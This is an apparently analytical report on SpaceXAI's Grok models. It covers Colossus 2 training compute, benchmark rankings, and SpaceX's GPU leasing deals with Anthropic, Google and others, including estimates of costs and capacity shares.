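At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which of them would become Grok 5.

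Grok 4.5 came out first, on July 8, 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) says the model was trained on "tens of thousands" of GB300 GPUs but doesn't name a site. No one has reported GB300s at Colossus 1, so the company almost certainly trained the model at Colossus 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports this, reporting that SpaceXAI used the same computing capacity it leases to Anthropic and Google.

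The size of Grok 4.5 is less certain. handyai's *Model Drop* notes that SpaceXAI launched the model without publishing a parameter count or a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits). But Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had described a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters. It was probably Grok 4.5, since Cursor trained that model jointly with SpaceXAI. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reports that pretraining the 1.5-trillion-parameter model used more than 100,000 GPUs. That is more than "tens of thousands" normally means, though the two figures may describe different stages of training. Either number of GPUs would fit in the first Colossus 2 building, in Tennessee.

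| Model | Release | Parameters | Training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 3 trillion | Colossus 1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 3 trillion | Colossus 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | Probably 1.5 trillion | Almost certainly Colossus 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | — | Not disclosed |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | 2.1 trillion, according to Musk | Not disclosed |
| Grok 4.8 | Beta versions only | — | Not disclosed |
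| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6 trillion announced | Colossus 2 |

The figure for Grok 4.7 comes from The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. SpaceXAI has not published the training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) for any model from Grok 4.5 onward.

xAI probably didn't do much of the training for its released models at MACROHARDRR. Local reporting still listed the building as under construction on September 4, after Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 had come out and less than three weeks before Grok 4.7. Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 are more likely to have been trained there. Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by November 10, so some of its pretraining could have taken place in Mississippi if part of the building was running by then.

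### How computing power improves a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. More computing power lets a company train a larger model, use more text, or both. The resulting improvement is fairly predictable, but each further gain takes more computing power than the last. Under a typical scaling law (a formula fitted to past training runs), each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the model's avoidable prediction error by a similar percentage.

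Reinforcement learning comes later and uses computing power to train the model through trial and error. Grok 4.5 attempted hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering and other technical work, and automated systems graded the results. Some attempts ran for many hours, so SpaceXAI let training continue across tens of thousands of GPUs without waiting for every attempt to finish.

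Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that a model learns nothing new from problems it can already solve, so many of the practice tasks had to be ones that even the best existing models failed. Adding GPUs can't make up for a lack of good tasks. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the software environments in which the model would work. Some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

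Researchers also need computing power for experiments. They usually test a new idea on small models before using it in an expensive training run, and many ideas fail. A company with more GPUs can test more ideas at once. These experiments may be the most valuable use of a large data center, but outsiders can't see how much of Colossus 2 is used for them.

A finished model can also do better if it has more computing power for each answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows how much this matters for one of OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. It tested GPT-6 Astra at five settings, which control how much text the model writes while working out its answers:

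| Effort setting | Text written during the tests | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million tokens | 3.1 minutes | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million tokens | 6.6 minutes | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million tokens | 8.0 minutes | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million tokens | 9.4 minutes | 55 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million tokens | 19.2 minutes | 57 |

Raising effort from low to medium added nine points and used about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from high to maximum added two points and used nearly 29 million more. The training was the same at each effort level, so a ranking of models depends partly on how much computing each one uses when it answers.

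Grok's history suggests that a bigger model isn't always better. If Truell's figure refers to Grok 4.5, the model has half as many parameters as Grok 4 had a year earlier, yet SpaceXAI calls it "our strongest model ever". Other companies have also done more with fewer parameters. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in early December with 750 billion parameters, some of which each token passes through repeatedly. According to 凤凰网, it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

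### 10^26 operations in under three days

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

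Colossus 2 could perform that many operations quickly. Based on its June estimate, Epoch AI projected that the complex would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 1, 2026. Suppose SpaceXAI used half of that capacity for one training run and the GPUs achieved 40 percent of their theoretical peak on 8-bit numbers, spending the rest of the time waiting for data or for one another.

- 550,000 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second at peak
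- 1.1 × 10^21 × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^20 operations per second in practice
- 10^26 ÷ (4.4 × 10^20) = about 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days

At that rate, half of Colossus 2 could do more than 30 such runs in three months. If the GPUs reached only 20 percent of their peak, each run would still take less than a week. Using 16-bit numbers throughout would also roughly double the time, since the GPUs process them at about half the speed.

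A similar calculation suggests that pretraining time alone doesn't explain why Grok 5 is late. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. Suppose Grok 5 works the same way, uses a tenth of its 6 trillion parameters on each token, and trains on 50 trillion tokens. The one-tenth share and the token count are assumptions, since the company has published neither.

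- 6 × 600 billion × 50 trillion = 1.8 × 10^26 operations
- 1.8 × 10^26 ÷ (4.4 × 10^20) = about 410,000 seconds, or 4.7 days

Even the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, running since October 2025, could have finished this run in nine or ten days at the same efficiency. If every token used all 6 trillion parameters, the run would take about 47 days on half of the complex, still much less than Grok 5's delay.

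Such estimates cover only one successful run, leaving out experiments, abandoned runs and data preparation. Reinforcement learning also tends to use GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time. So a company might need months and much more computing power to produce a model whose final run takes less than a week.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figure doesn't mean that Anthropic needs few chips. It does make it hard to argue that Grok trails Claude because SpaceXAI lacks a data center large enough for a training run.

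### The largest sites and each company's total

The largest sites that Anthropic and OpenAI use are both smaller than Colossus 2. Anthropic's is the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, and OpenAI's is in Abilene, Texas. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI.

| Site | User | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic | 1,246 megawatts | About 1.5 million |
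| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | About 820,000 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 824 megawatts | About 1 million |

The computing figures for New Carlisle and Abilene are projections that Epoch AI made earlier in the year. The Abilene projection seems to have come true, because it works out to about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, almost the same as Colossus 2. At that ratio, Epoch AI's late May estimate of 510,000 H100-equivalents would have needed only about 420 megawatts. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity because it uses Amazon's own chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

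Colossus 2 took longer to become the largest site than some analysts expected. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that Colossus 2 would surpass Meta and Anthropic in data center capacity for a single training cluster by the third quarter of that year. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sites were in turn the largest by working chips from October 2025 until the summer of 2026. SemiAnalysis counted space, power and cooling ready for GPUs, which can be in place well before the chips.

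The record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 grows to 1,776 megawatts by March 2027, as Epoch AI projects, it would have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. It might then remain the largest site until November 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million.

SpaceXAI's position looks weaker when all of each company's sites are counted, because Anthropic and OpenAI spread their work over several sites. Epoch AI lists the users of each site it tracks, so readers can add up its figures by company, though each company's share of a shared site is usually unknown.

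For Anthropic at the end of November 2026, the sum is:

- New Carlisle: 820,000
- Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi: 510,000
- Amazon's site in Ridgeland, Mississippi: 170,000
- Colossus 1: 280,000
- Total: about 1.8 million H100-equivalents

Anthropic also shares a site at Lake Mariner, New York, with G42. Counting the whole site would add 270,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX cover about 325,000 GPUs, according to 凤凰网. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, so the other 95,000 are probably at Colossus 2 and would add 240,000 H100-equivalents. That brings the total to at most 2.3 million, not counting the chips Anthropic rents from Google.

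OpenAI is the only user of Abilene and a Microsoft site called Project Osmium, which together have about 1.15 million. It shares three other sites with Microsoft, in Atlanta, Wisconsin and Goodyear, Arizona, which together have 1.4 million. Its total is therefore between 1.15 million and 2.55 million.

SpaceXAI owns about 1.75 million at its two complexes, but it can't use all of them for Grok. Subtracting Colossus 1 and Anthropic's probable share of Colossus 2 leaves about 1.2 million, and Google's lease may reduce that further. So although SpaceXAI has the largest site, it probably has less computing power for its own models than either OpenAI or Anthropic.

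These totals have large errors. Some of the expansions after June are projections, including 300,000 of the H100-equivalents in Madison County, and Epoch AI tracks less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. It probably misses more of the capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from many suppliers, than of that used by SpaceXAI, whose data centers are concentrated around Memphis. If so, the real gap is wider than these totals suggest.

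### Grok's place in the rankings

An independent ranking by Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4 slightly ahead of the best models from Google and OpenAI in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Grok 4 also led the publicly available models on two tests of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

After that, Grok fell behind until Grok 4.5 came out a year later. It scored 54 points, 16 more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). That put it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63, and Claude Fable 5, at 62.

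Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as having returned to the top ranks of AI. Musk predicted that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models".

Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, 18 days after GPT-6 Astra. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Grok 4.7 easily beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design, but GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok 4.7 on chip design. That result doesn't contradict Musk's prediction, which he made before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

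On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Grok 4.7, which had been available for five weeks, must have scored 50 or less if Artificial Analysis had tested it by then.

The new index uses harder tests, so the drop from 61 to 50 or below doesn't mean that Grok got worse. Grok's fall in the ranking is more informative, although the choice of tests may have contributed to that as well. The new version dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Grok 4.6 had ranked second to Opus 5. It also gives more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which now make up 60 percent of the index. Models can't have learned the private material from public text, so these tests usually measure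 ability better.

By November 17 the leaders had moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra, which puts its score at about 62. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. If Grok 4.7 still had 50 points or fewer, it was at least 12 points behind OpenAI's best model and further behind Anthropic's.

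Grok had also lost its lead in value for money. SpaceXAI had advertised Grok 4.5 as cheap and efficient. On one coding test, it used about 16,000 tokens per task on average, while Opus 4.8 used 67,000. In November, Artificial Analysis compared each model's score with the cost of completing its tests. For every Grok model, a competitor scored at least as well at the same cost or less. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no cheaper model could match.

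Test results that a company reports itself deserve more caution than these rankings. SpaceXAI published two sets of results for Grok 4.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. When each model ran in its own maker's harness (the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a task), Grok 4.5 solved 62 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 about 56 percent. When another company, DataCurve, ran a newer version of the test with the same harness for all the models, Grok 4.5 solved 53 percent and Opus 4.8 59 percent. Grok's lead in the first comparison may therefore have come from the harness rather than the model.

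Cursor also disclosed that part of an old version of its code had accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding test. Cursor left that test out of its published results and removed the data for future models.

Rankings can also change quickly. Google's best score rose from 50 to 60 in three weeks. In November, when a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He expected Grok 5 to surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months.

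### Computing power as an explanation

A shortage of computing power is the simplest explanation for Grok's position, but the timing doesn't fit well. Grok came closest to the leaders in August and then fell back, while Colossus 2 kept growing. The complex had more than a third more computing capacity at the end of November than in June. But OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding too, and Abilene alone doubled in size between May and November, so SpaceXAI may have added capacity without catching up to its competitors.

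SpaceXAI also rents hundreds of thousands of GPUs to Anthropic, which would be an odd choice if it urgently needed them to finish Grok 5. It may have wanted the money, or its researchers may not have been ready to use that many chips. Axios pointed out in July that the company might eventually have to choose between renting out its capacity and using it for its own models.

Progress in China is further evidence that computing power isn't decisive. In August, Grok 4.6 was only slightly ahead of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The only data center in mainland China on Epoch AI's list has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth as many as Colossus 2. Kimi's developer probably had far less computing power than SpaceXAI, even though Epoch AI surely misses many Chinese sites and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

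A lack of computing power for experiments is harder to rule out. If OpenAI and Anthropic have about twice as much in total, they can test more ideas and may find better training methods. Their apparent advantage in algorithms could then come partly from having had more computing power a year or two earlier.

### Software and data

SpaceXAI's engineers evidently thought their software was wasting the hardware. They spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training, reinforcement learning and inference in C and C++, which give programmers close control over the machine. Engineers who had worked on Starlink and SpaceX's Starship rocket helped. The new programs replaced JAX, a Google library for training AI models, and SGLang, an open-source system for running them.

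Musk cited the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The team had also made extensive changes to the examples that teach the model how to respond. On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8's scores were improving during reinforcement learning but that he was not impressed by its current state. The rewrite may have contributed to the gap that autumn by taking up engineers' time, even if it improves later models.

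Data probably explains much of Grok's improvement in the summer. Cursor supplied trillions of tokens recording how programmers and AI agents work with code, and Grok 4.5 then scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI also changed the chips, the reinforcement learning and other things at the same time, so the whole gain can't be credited to the data. Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, and one of its main improvements was a longer training run with AI-generated data, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

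Some of Grok's earlier training data came from its competitors. Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had partly used distillation, which meant training its model on answers from OpenAI's models. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up with a competitor, but it doesn't help much in overtaking one because the new model mostly learns what the other model can already do.

Musk plans to use all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years to make Grok 5 the world's best AI engineer. No competitor has this data. The data could make Grok much better at designing rockets and satellites, but there is no obvious reason to expect a similar gain in law, medicine or ordinary programming.

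### Staff departures

All 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, and the company reorganized its Grok team again in May. Its next models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, were its biggest advances in a year, which suggests that the departures had not crippled it. But the departed researchers may have done some of the early work on those models, and the loss of their experience could take longer to show in a project as large as Grok 5.

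SpaceX also gained staff through its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which it completed on August 14. Truell became SpaceXAI's chief product officer. Cursor's staff had already helped to train Grok 4.5, so the company had replaced some of the lost expertise before the purchase was final. It is less clear whether Cursor's engineers can also make up for the loss of the founders' experience with very large pretraining runs, since Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, was smaller and specialized in coding.

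Algorithms and data are the best-supported of these explanations, because the final training run for most Claude models would have taken only days on part of Colossus 2. Grok 5 will be a harder test of what SpaceXAI can do with its hardware, because it is planned to have nearly three times as many parameters as Grok 4.7. But it will also use the rewritten software and SpaceX's own data, so even if it takes first place, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the improvement came from its size unless the company publishes its training compute and compares Grok 5 with smaller models trained the same way.

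## Renting the computing capacity to Anthropic and others

xAI built its Memphis data centers to train Grok, but by late 2026 SpaceXAI was probably renting out more than half of their GPUs, mostly to Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 and then part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The two companies have expanded the deal since, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is almost as much as xAI's revenue for the whole of 2025.

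### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced the first agreement on May 6, 2026. Anthropic would get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. After meeting the company's staff, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector," Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. He added that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

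Later in May, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, announced that the company would also use part of Colossus 2, according to Verdict. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, for a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). A revised S-1, quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, listed the capacity as about 325,000 GPUs, along with CPUs, storage and networking.

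Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the $45 billion was not guaranteed. Musk called the deal a "180-day lease" and said the term was short because SpaceX might need the computers back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

Anthropic disclosed newer terms in its October prospectus for its own share sale. It may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under agreements that run into 2029. Its monthly payments will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic could therefore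 leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

Those dates limit what Anthropic must pay from December onward:

- Four months × $3.1 billion = about $12 billion, if nearly all the money falls under the first agreement
- Six months × $3.1 billion = about $19 billion, if nearly all of it falls under the second

The firm commitment from December is thus at most about a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

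### Google, Cursor and other users

Google agreed on June 5 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in total (Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026)), for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. If SpaceX had not delivered them by September 30, Google could have ended the agreement or taken fewer. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google was paying about $920 million a month in late October, so SpaceX probably delivered on time. After December 31, Google can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

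Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Nvidia has invested in Reflection and also sells chips to SpaceX.

Cursor was also an outside user when it trained its own coding model at Colossus 2, before SpaceX bought the company in August. No price for that use is public. Cursor's work now competes with Grok's for SpaceX's machines but brings in no rent.

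In September, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, announced a contract worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1 without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) treats the customer as new, but it may well be Anthropic, which expects its payments to reach the full rate in December. The totals also fit. 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* links to a September 30 report that Anthropic's commitment had doubled to as much as $84.5 billion. Three years at $1.11 billion a month comes to $40 billion, and adding the original $45 billion gives $85 billion.

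| Customer | Monthly payment | Period | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | Through May 2029 | About 325,000 |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion from December 2026 | Into 2029 | Not disclosed |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026–June 2029 | About 110,000 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Through 2029 | Not disclosed |
| Unnamed, possibly Anthropic | $1.11 billion | From December 2026 | Not disclosed |

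Johnsen put SpaceX's hosting contracts at $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). The figures in the table add up to the same total with Anthropic at its June rate. With Anthropic at $3.1 billion a month, the contracts total about $50 billion a year if the unnamed customer is Anthropic, and $63 billion if it isn't.

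SpaceX also talked with Microsoft over the summer about leasing it capacity, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Neither company has announced a deal.

### The price of a GPU

Google's terms are the easiest to convert into a price, because SpaceX disclosed both the fee and the number of GPUs:

- $920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs = about $8,400 per GPU per month
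- $8,400 ÷ 730 hours = about $11.50 an hour

Anthropic's June terms work out much cheaper, at about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.30 an hour. Most of its GPUs were the older ones in Colossus 1. Suppose Anthropic paid Google's price for the roughly 95,000 GPUs it probably had at Colossus 2:

- 95,000 × $8,400 = about $800 million
- $1.25 billion − $800 million = $450 million
- $450 million ÷ 230,000 GPUs = about $1,960 a month, or $2.70 an hour

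That would be an ordinary price for Colossus 1, since H100s commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour in late 2025.

Google's price is high by comparison. In 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI computers, listed GB200s at $10.50 per GPU per hour. That was a public price for small customers, and a company renting 110,000 GPUs for almost three years would normally expect a large discount.

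According to Verdict, Google's fee also covers CPUs, memory and associated components. It presumably covers electricity, cooling and maintenance too, and the GPUs may be the newer GB300s. These differences may explain part of the price, but the main reason is probably that Google wanted a lot of capacity quickly and the right to give it up again. Anthropic describes the same premium in its amended prospectus, where it says its short-term computing capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

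If Colossus 2 cost about $78,000 per GPU, as Epoch AI's cost model implies, Google's rent would cover SpaceX's investment in a little over nine months, not counting running costs. Even if Google gave notice as early as possible and left at the end of March, it would have paid about $50,000 per GPU at the full rate.

### Which buildings serve which customers

Only Colossus 1 has a publicly known tenant. Epoch AI doesn't assign any of the users of Colossus 2 to a building.

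Anthropic started using Colossus 2 in June 2026, when the Macrohard building in Tennessee held most and perhaps all of the working GPUs, so the first machines Anthropic used there were probably in Tennessee. Google's 110,000 GPUs are about as many as SpaceX installs in one cluster, so Google may have a whole cluster to itself. That cluster could be in the Macrohard building or MACROHARDRR, since SpaceX had until the end of September to deliver it.

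Customers have probably also rented some of the newer buildings, because payments that begin in December are likely for capacity that comes online around then. Spam, the inference building due to open that month, would suit Anthropic, which rented Colossus 1 to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. But neither company has linked Anthropic to the building.

### How much is left for Grok

SpaceX doesn't publish how it divides Colossus 2. The payments allow a rough estimate on these assumptions:

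- Colossus 2 had about 580,000 GPUs at the end of November, the figure derived from Epoch AI's estimate.
- Anthropic's June terms cover 95,000 of them, because the other 230,000 are at Colossus 1.
- Google has 110,000.
- All other rented GPUs cost what Google pays, so $150 million a month buys Reflection about 18,000.
- The increase in Anthropic's payments from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion buys it about 220,000 more.
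- If the unnamed customer isn't Anthropic, it gets about 130,000.

| Colossus 2 | GPUs rented out | Left if 580,000 are installed | Left if Musk's 1.19 million are installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the December deliveries | About 220,000 | About 360,000 | — |
| After them, if the unnamed customer is Anthropic | About 440,000 | About 140,000 | About 750,000 |
| After them, if it is another company | About 570,000 | About 10,000 | About 620,000 |

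Grok and Cursor share the remaining capacity. Before the December deliveries, this was about 900,000 H100-equivalents, less than the 1.2 million left after subtracting only Anthropic's share under the June terms.

The estimate of 10,000 is hard to believe, since SpaceXAI was training Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 at the time. Either the unnamed customer is Anthropic, or SpaceX was counting on new GPUs to fill the December orders, or both. The estimate would also change if Anthropic pays 25 percent more per GPU than Google, because its extra $1.85 billion a month would then buy about 177,000 GPUs instead of 220,000. The number of GPUs installed is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, which alone could add more than 200,000 GPUs to Grok's share.

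The speed of construction therefore matters more for Grok than the size of the complex. If SpaceX delivers its customers' GPUs on time but the rest of the expansion is late, SpaceXAI will have to train its models with much less computing capacity than it had in the autumn.

### Spare capacity

Musk said in May that SpaceXAI could spare Colossus 1. This is plausible, because SpaceX's computing capacity had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to the end of June, according to Fortune (2026), and Colossus 1's mix of chips made it the worse site for training Grok. The design company ZURB claims on its website that xAI rented the site out after struggling with latency and chip bottlenecks. That is weak evidence, but the mix of chips would cause that kind of trouble. It causes much less trouble for inference, so Colossus 1 was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceXAI.

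Spare capacity doesn't explain the later deals, because a company with surplus computers would stop buying more. Google and Anthropic are renting GPUs in the newer complex, where Grok is trained, and SpaceX signed contracts in the summer and autumn for machines it was still installing.

### A more profitable business

SpaceX has so far earned far more from renting out computing capacity than from Grok. Its AI segment lost money in 2025, when it had no large computing customers, but probably made a profit in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut reported that the segment's revenue passed Starlink's that quarter. Knuhtsen and colleagues call SpaceX "the most profitable neocloud on earth" (a neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI computers) because of the Anthropic and Google deals. They expect SpaceX to build another data center for outside customers at Terafab, its planned chip factory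 in Texas.

The Information also describes Musk as reluctant at first and later fully committed to the business, which fits the contracts. In May, Musk wanted a short lease so that he could take the computers back, but by October SpaceX had agreed to give up that right until early 2027.

The profits could shrink. Customers pay a premium because GPUs are scarce, but many companies, including SpaceX, are adding more. Its chips will also lose value as Nvidia releases better ones. SpaceX has a good chance of recovering its costs on the GPUs it has already leased, but those it installs in 2027 may earn less.

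### Paying for the expansion

The rent also helps SpaceX keep building. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI facilities, and Anthropic paid it about $5 billion. From December, the known contracts should bring in at least $12.5 billion a quarter, about three-quarters of what SpaceX spent on AI facilities in the third quarter.

SpaceX's plans are growing faster than its rental income, however. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it now aims to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt of IT power, that would cost almost $500 billion, or ten years of rental income at $50 billion a year. SpaceX would have to borrow most of it, and lenders are more willing to finance a data center that already has paying customers. In October, the site that published 杨's article reported that SpaceX had completed $40 billion in debt financing for GPUs,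 according to Musk.

Lenders may give less weight to contracts that customers can cancel in 90 days. Musk argues that SpaceX is safer than other neoclouds because it also earns money from Starlink and rocket launches. He wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue "independent of AI data centers."

SpaceX could have had all of these motives. Spare capacity accounts well for the first lease of Colossus 1, while profit and the need for money explain why SpaceX later rented out newer machines that Grok could have used.

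### Why Anthropic rents from a competitor

Anthropic needed computers sooner than its other suppliers could provide them. Its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the time of the May deal, and it had been rationing access to Claude, according to Morningstar. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying subscribers and stopped reducing some subscribers' limits at busy times.

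SpaceX could deliver computing capacity to Anthropic within a month, sooner than Anthropic's other large suppliers. Amazon was to supply nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom begins in 2027.

Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second. It attributes the increase partly to $5.0 billion of short-term capacity. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer in the same quarter.

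Relying on SpaceX has other drawbacks, because SpaceXAI competes with Claude and Musk has openly said he might want the computers back. From 2027, he could give notice just before a Grok training run, leaving Anthropic three months to find replacements. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns investors of similar risks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could put their own computing needs first or learn about its business.

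The legal dispute over the Southaven turbines is a further risk for Colossus 2, because a court order could cut its power supply. Such an order would not affect Colossus 1, which has a separate power supply. When Anthropic announced the deal, it mentioned its promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its US data centers, but did not mention pollution from gas turbines.

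### SpaceX's dependence on one customer

SpaceX received 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from a company it identified only as "Customer B." Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Customer B was Anthropic, and Anthropic's figure for short-term capacity supports the report. The only other customer above 10 percent, possibly several US government agencies counted together, contributed 16.6 percent.

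The share amounts to about $5.03 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue, and should rise further. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, that would be about 49 percent of the company's total revenue, or 43 percent if the total also included a full quarter of Google's rent.

In May, the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it hadn't published the Anthropic contracts. A company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX's lawyers answered that it didn't depend on these, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers." That argument was stronger in June, when Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, than it is now. SpaceX could probably find new tenants for the GPUs while they remain scarce, but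 finding tenants who would pay the same $3.1 billion a month would be much harder, especially if Anthropic left because cheaper capacity had become available.

Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease computers in dedicated data centers, under a program called Anthropic Direct. It plans to use them to replace short-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because its capacity is expensive and its contracts are easy to cancel. But much of the replacement capacity will arrive after the middle of 2027. Anthropic would gain little by leaving in April if it then had to ration Claude again, so SpaceX is more likely to lose the business in late 2027 or 2028 than at the first opportunity.

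## The Macrohard software project behind the name

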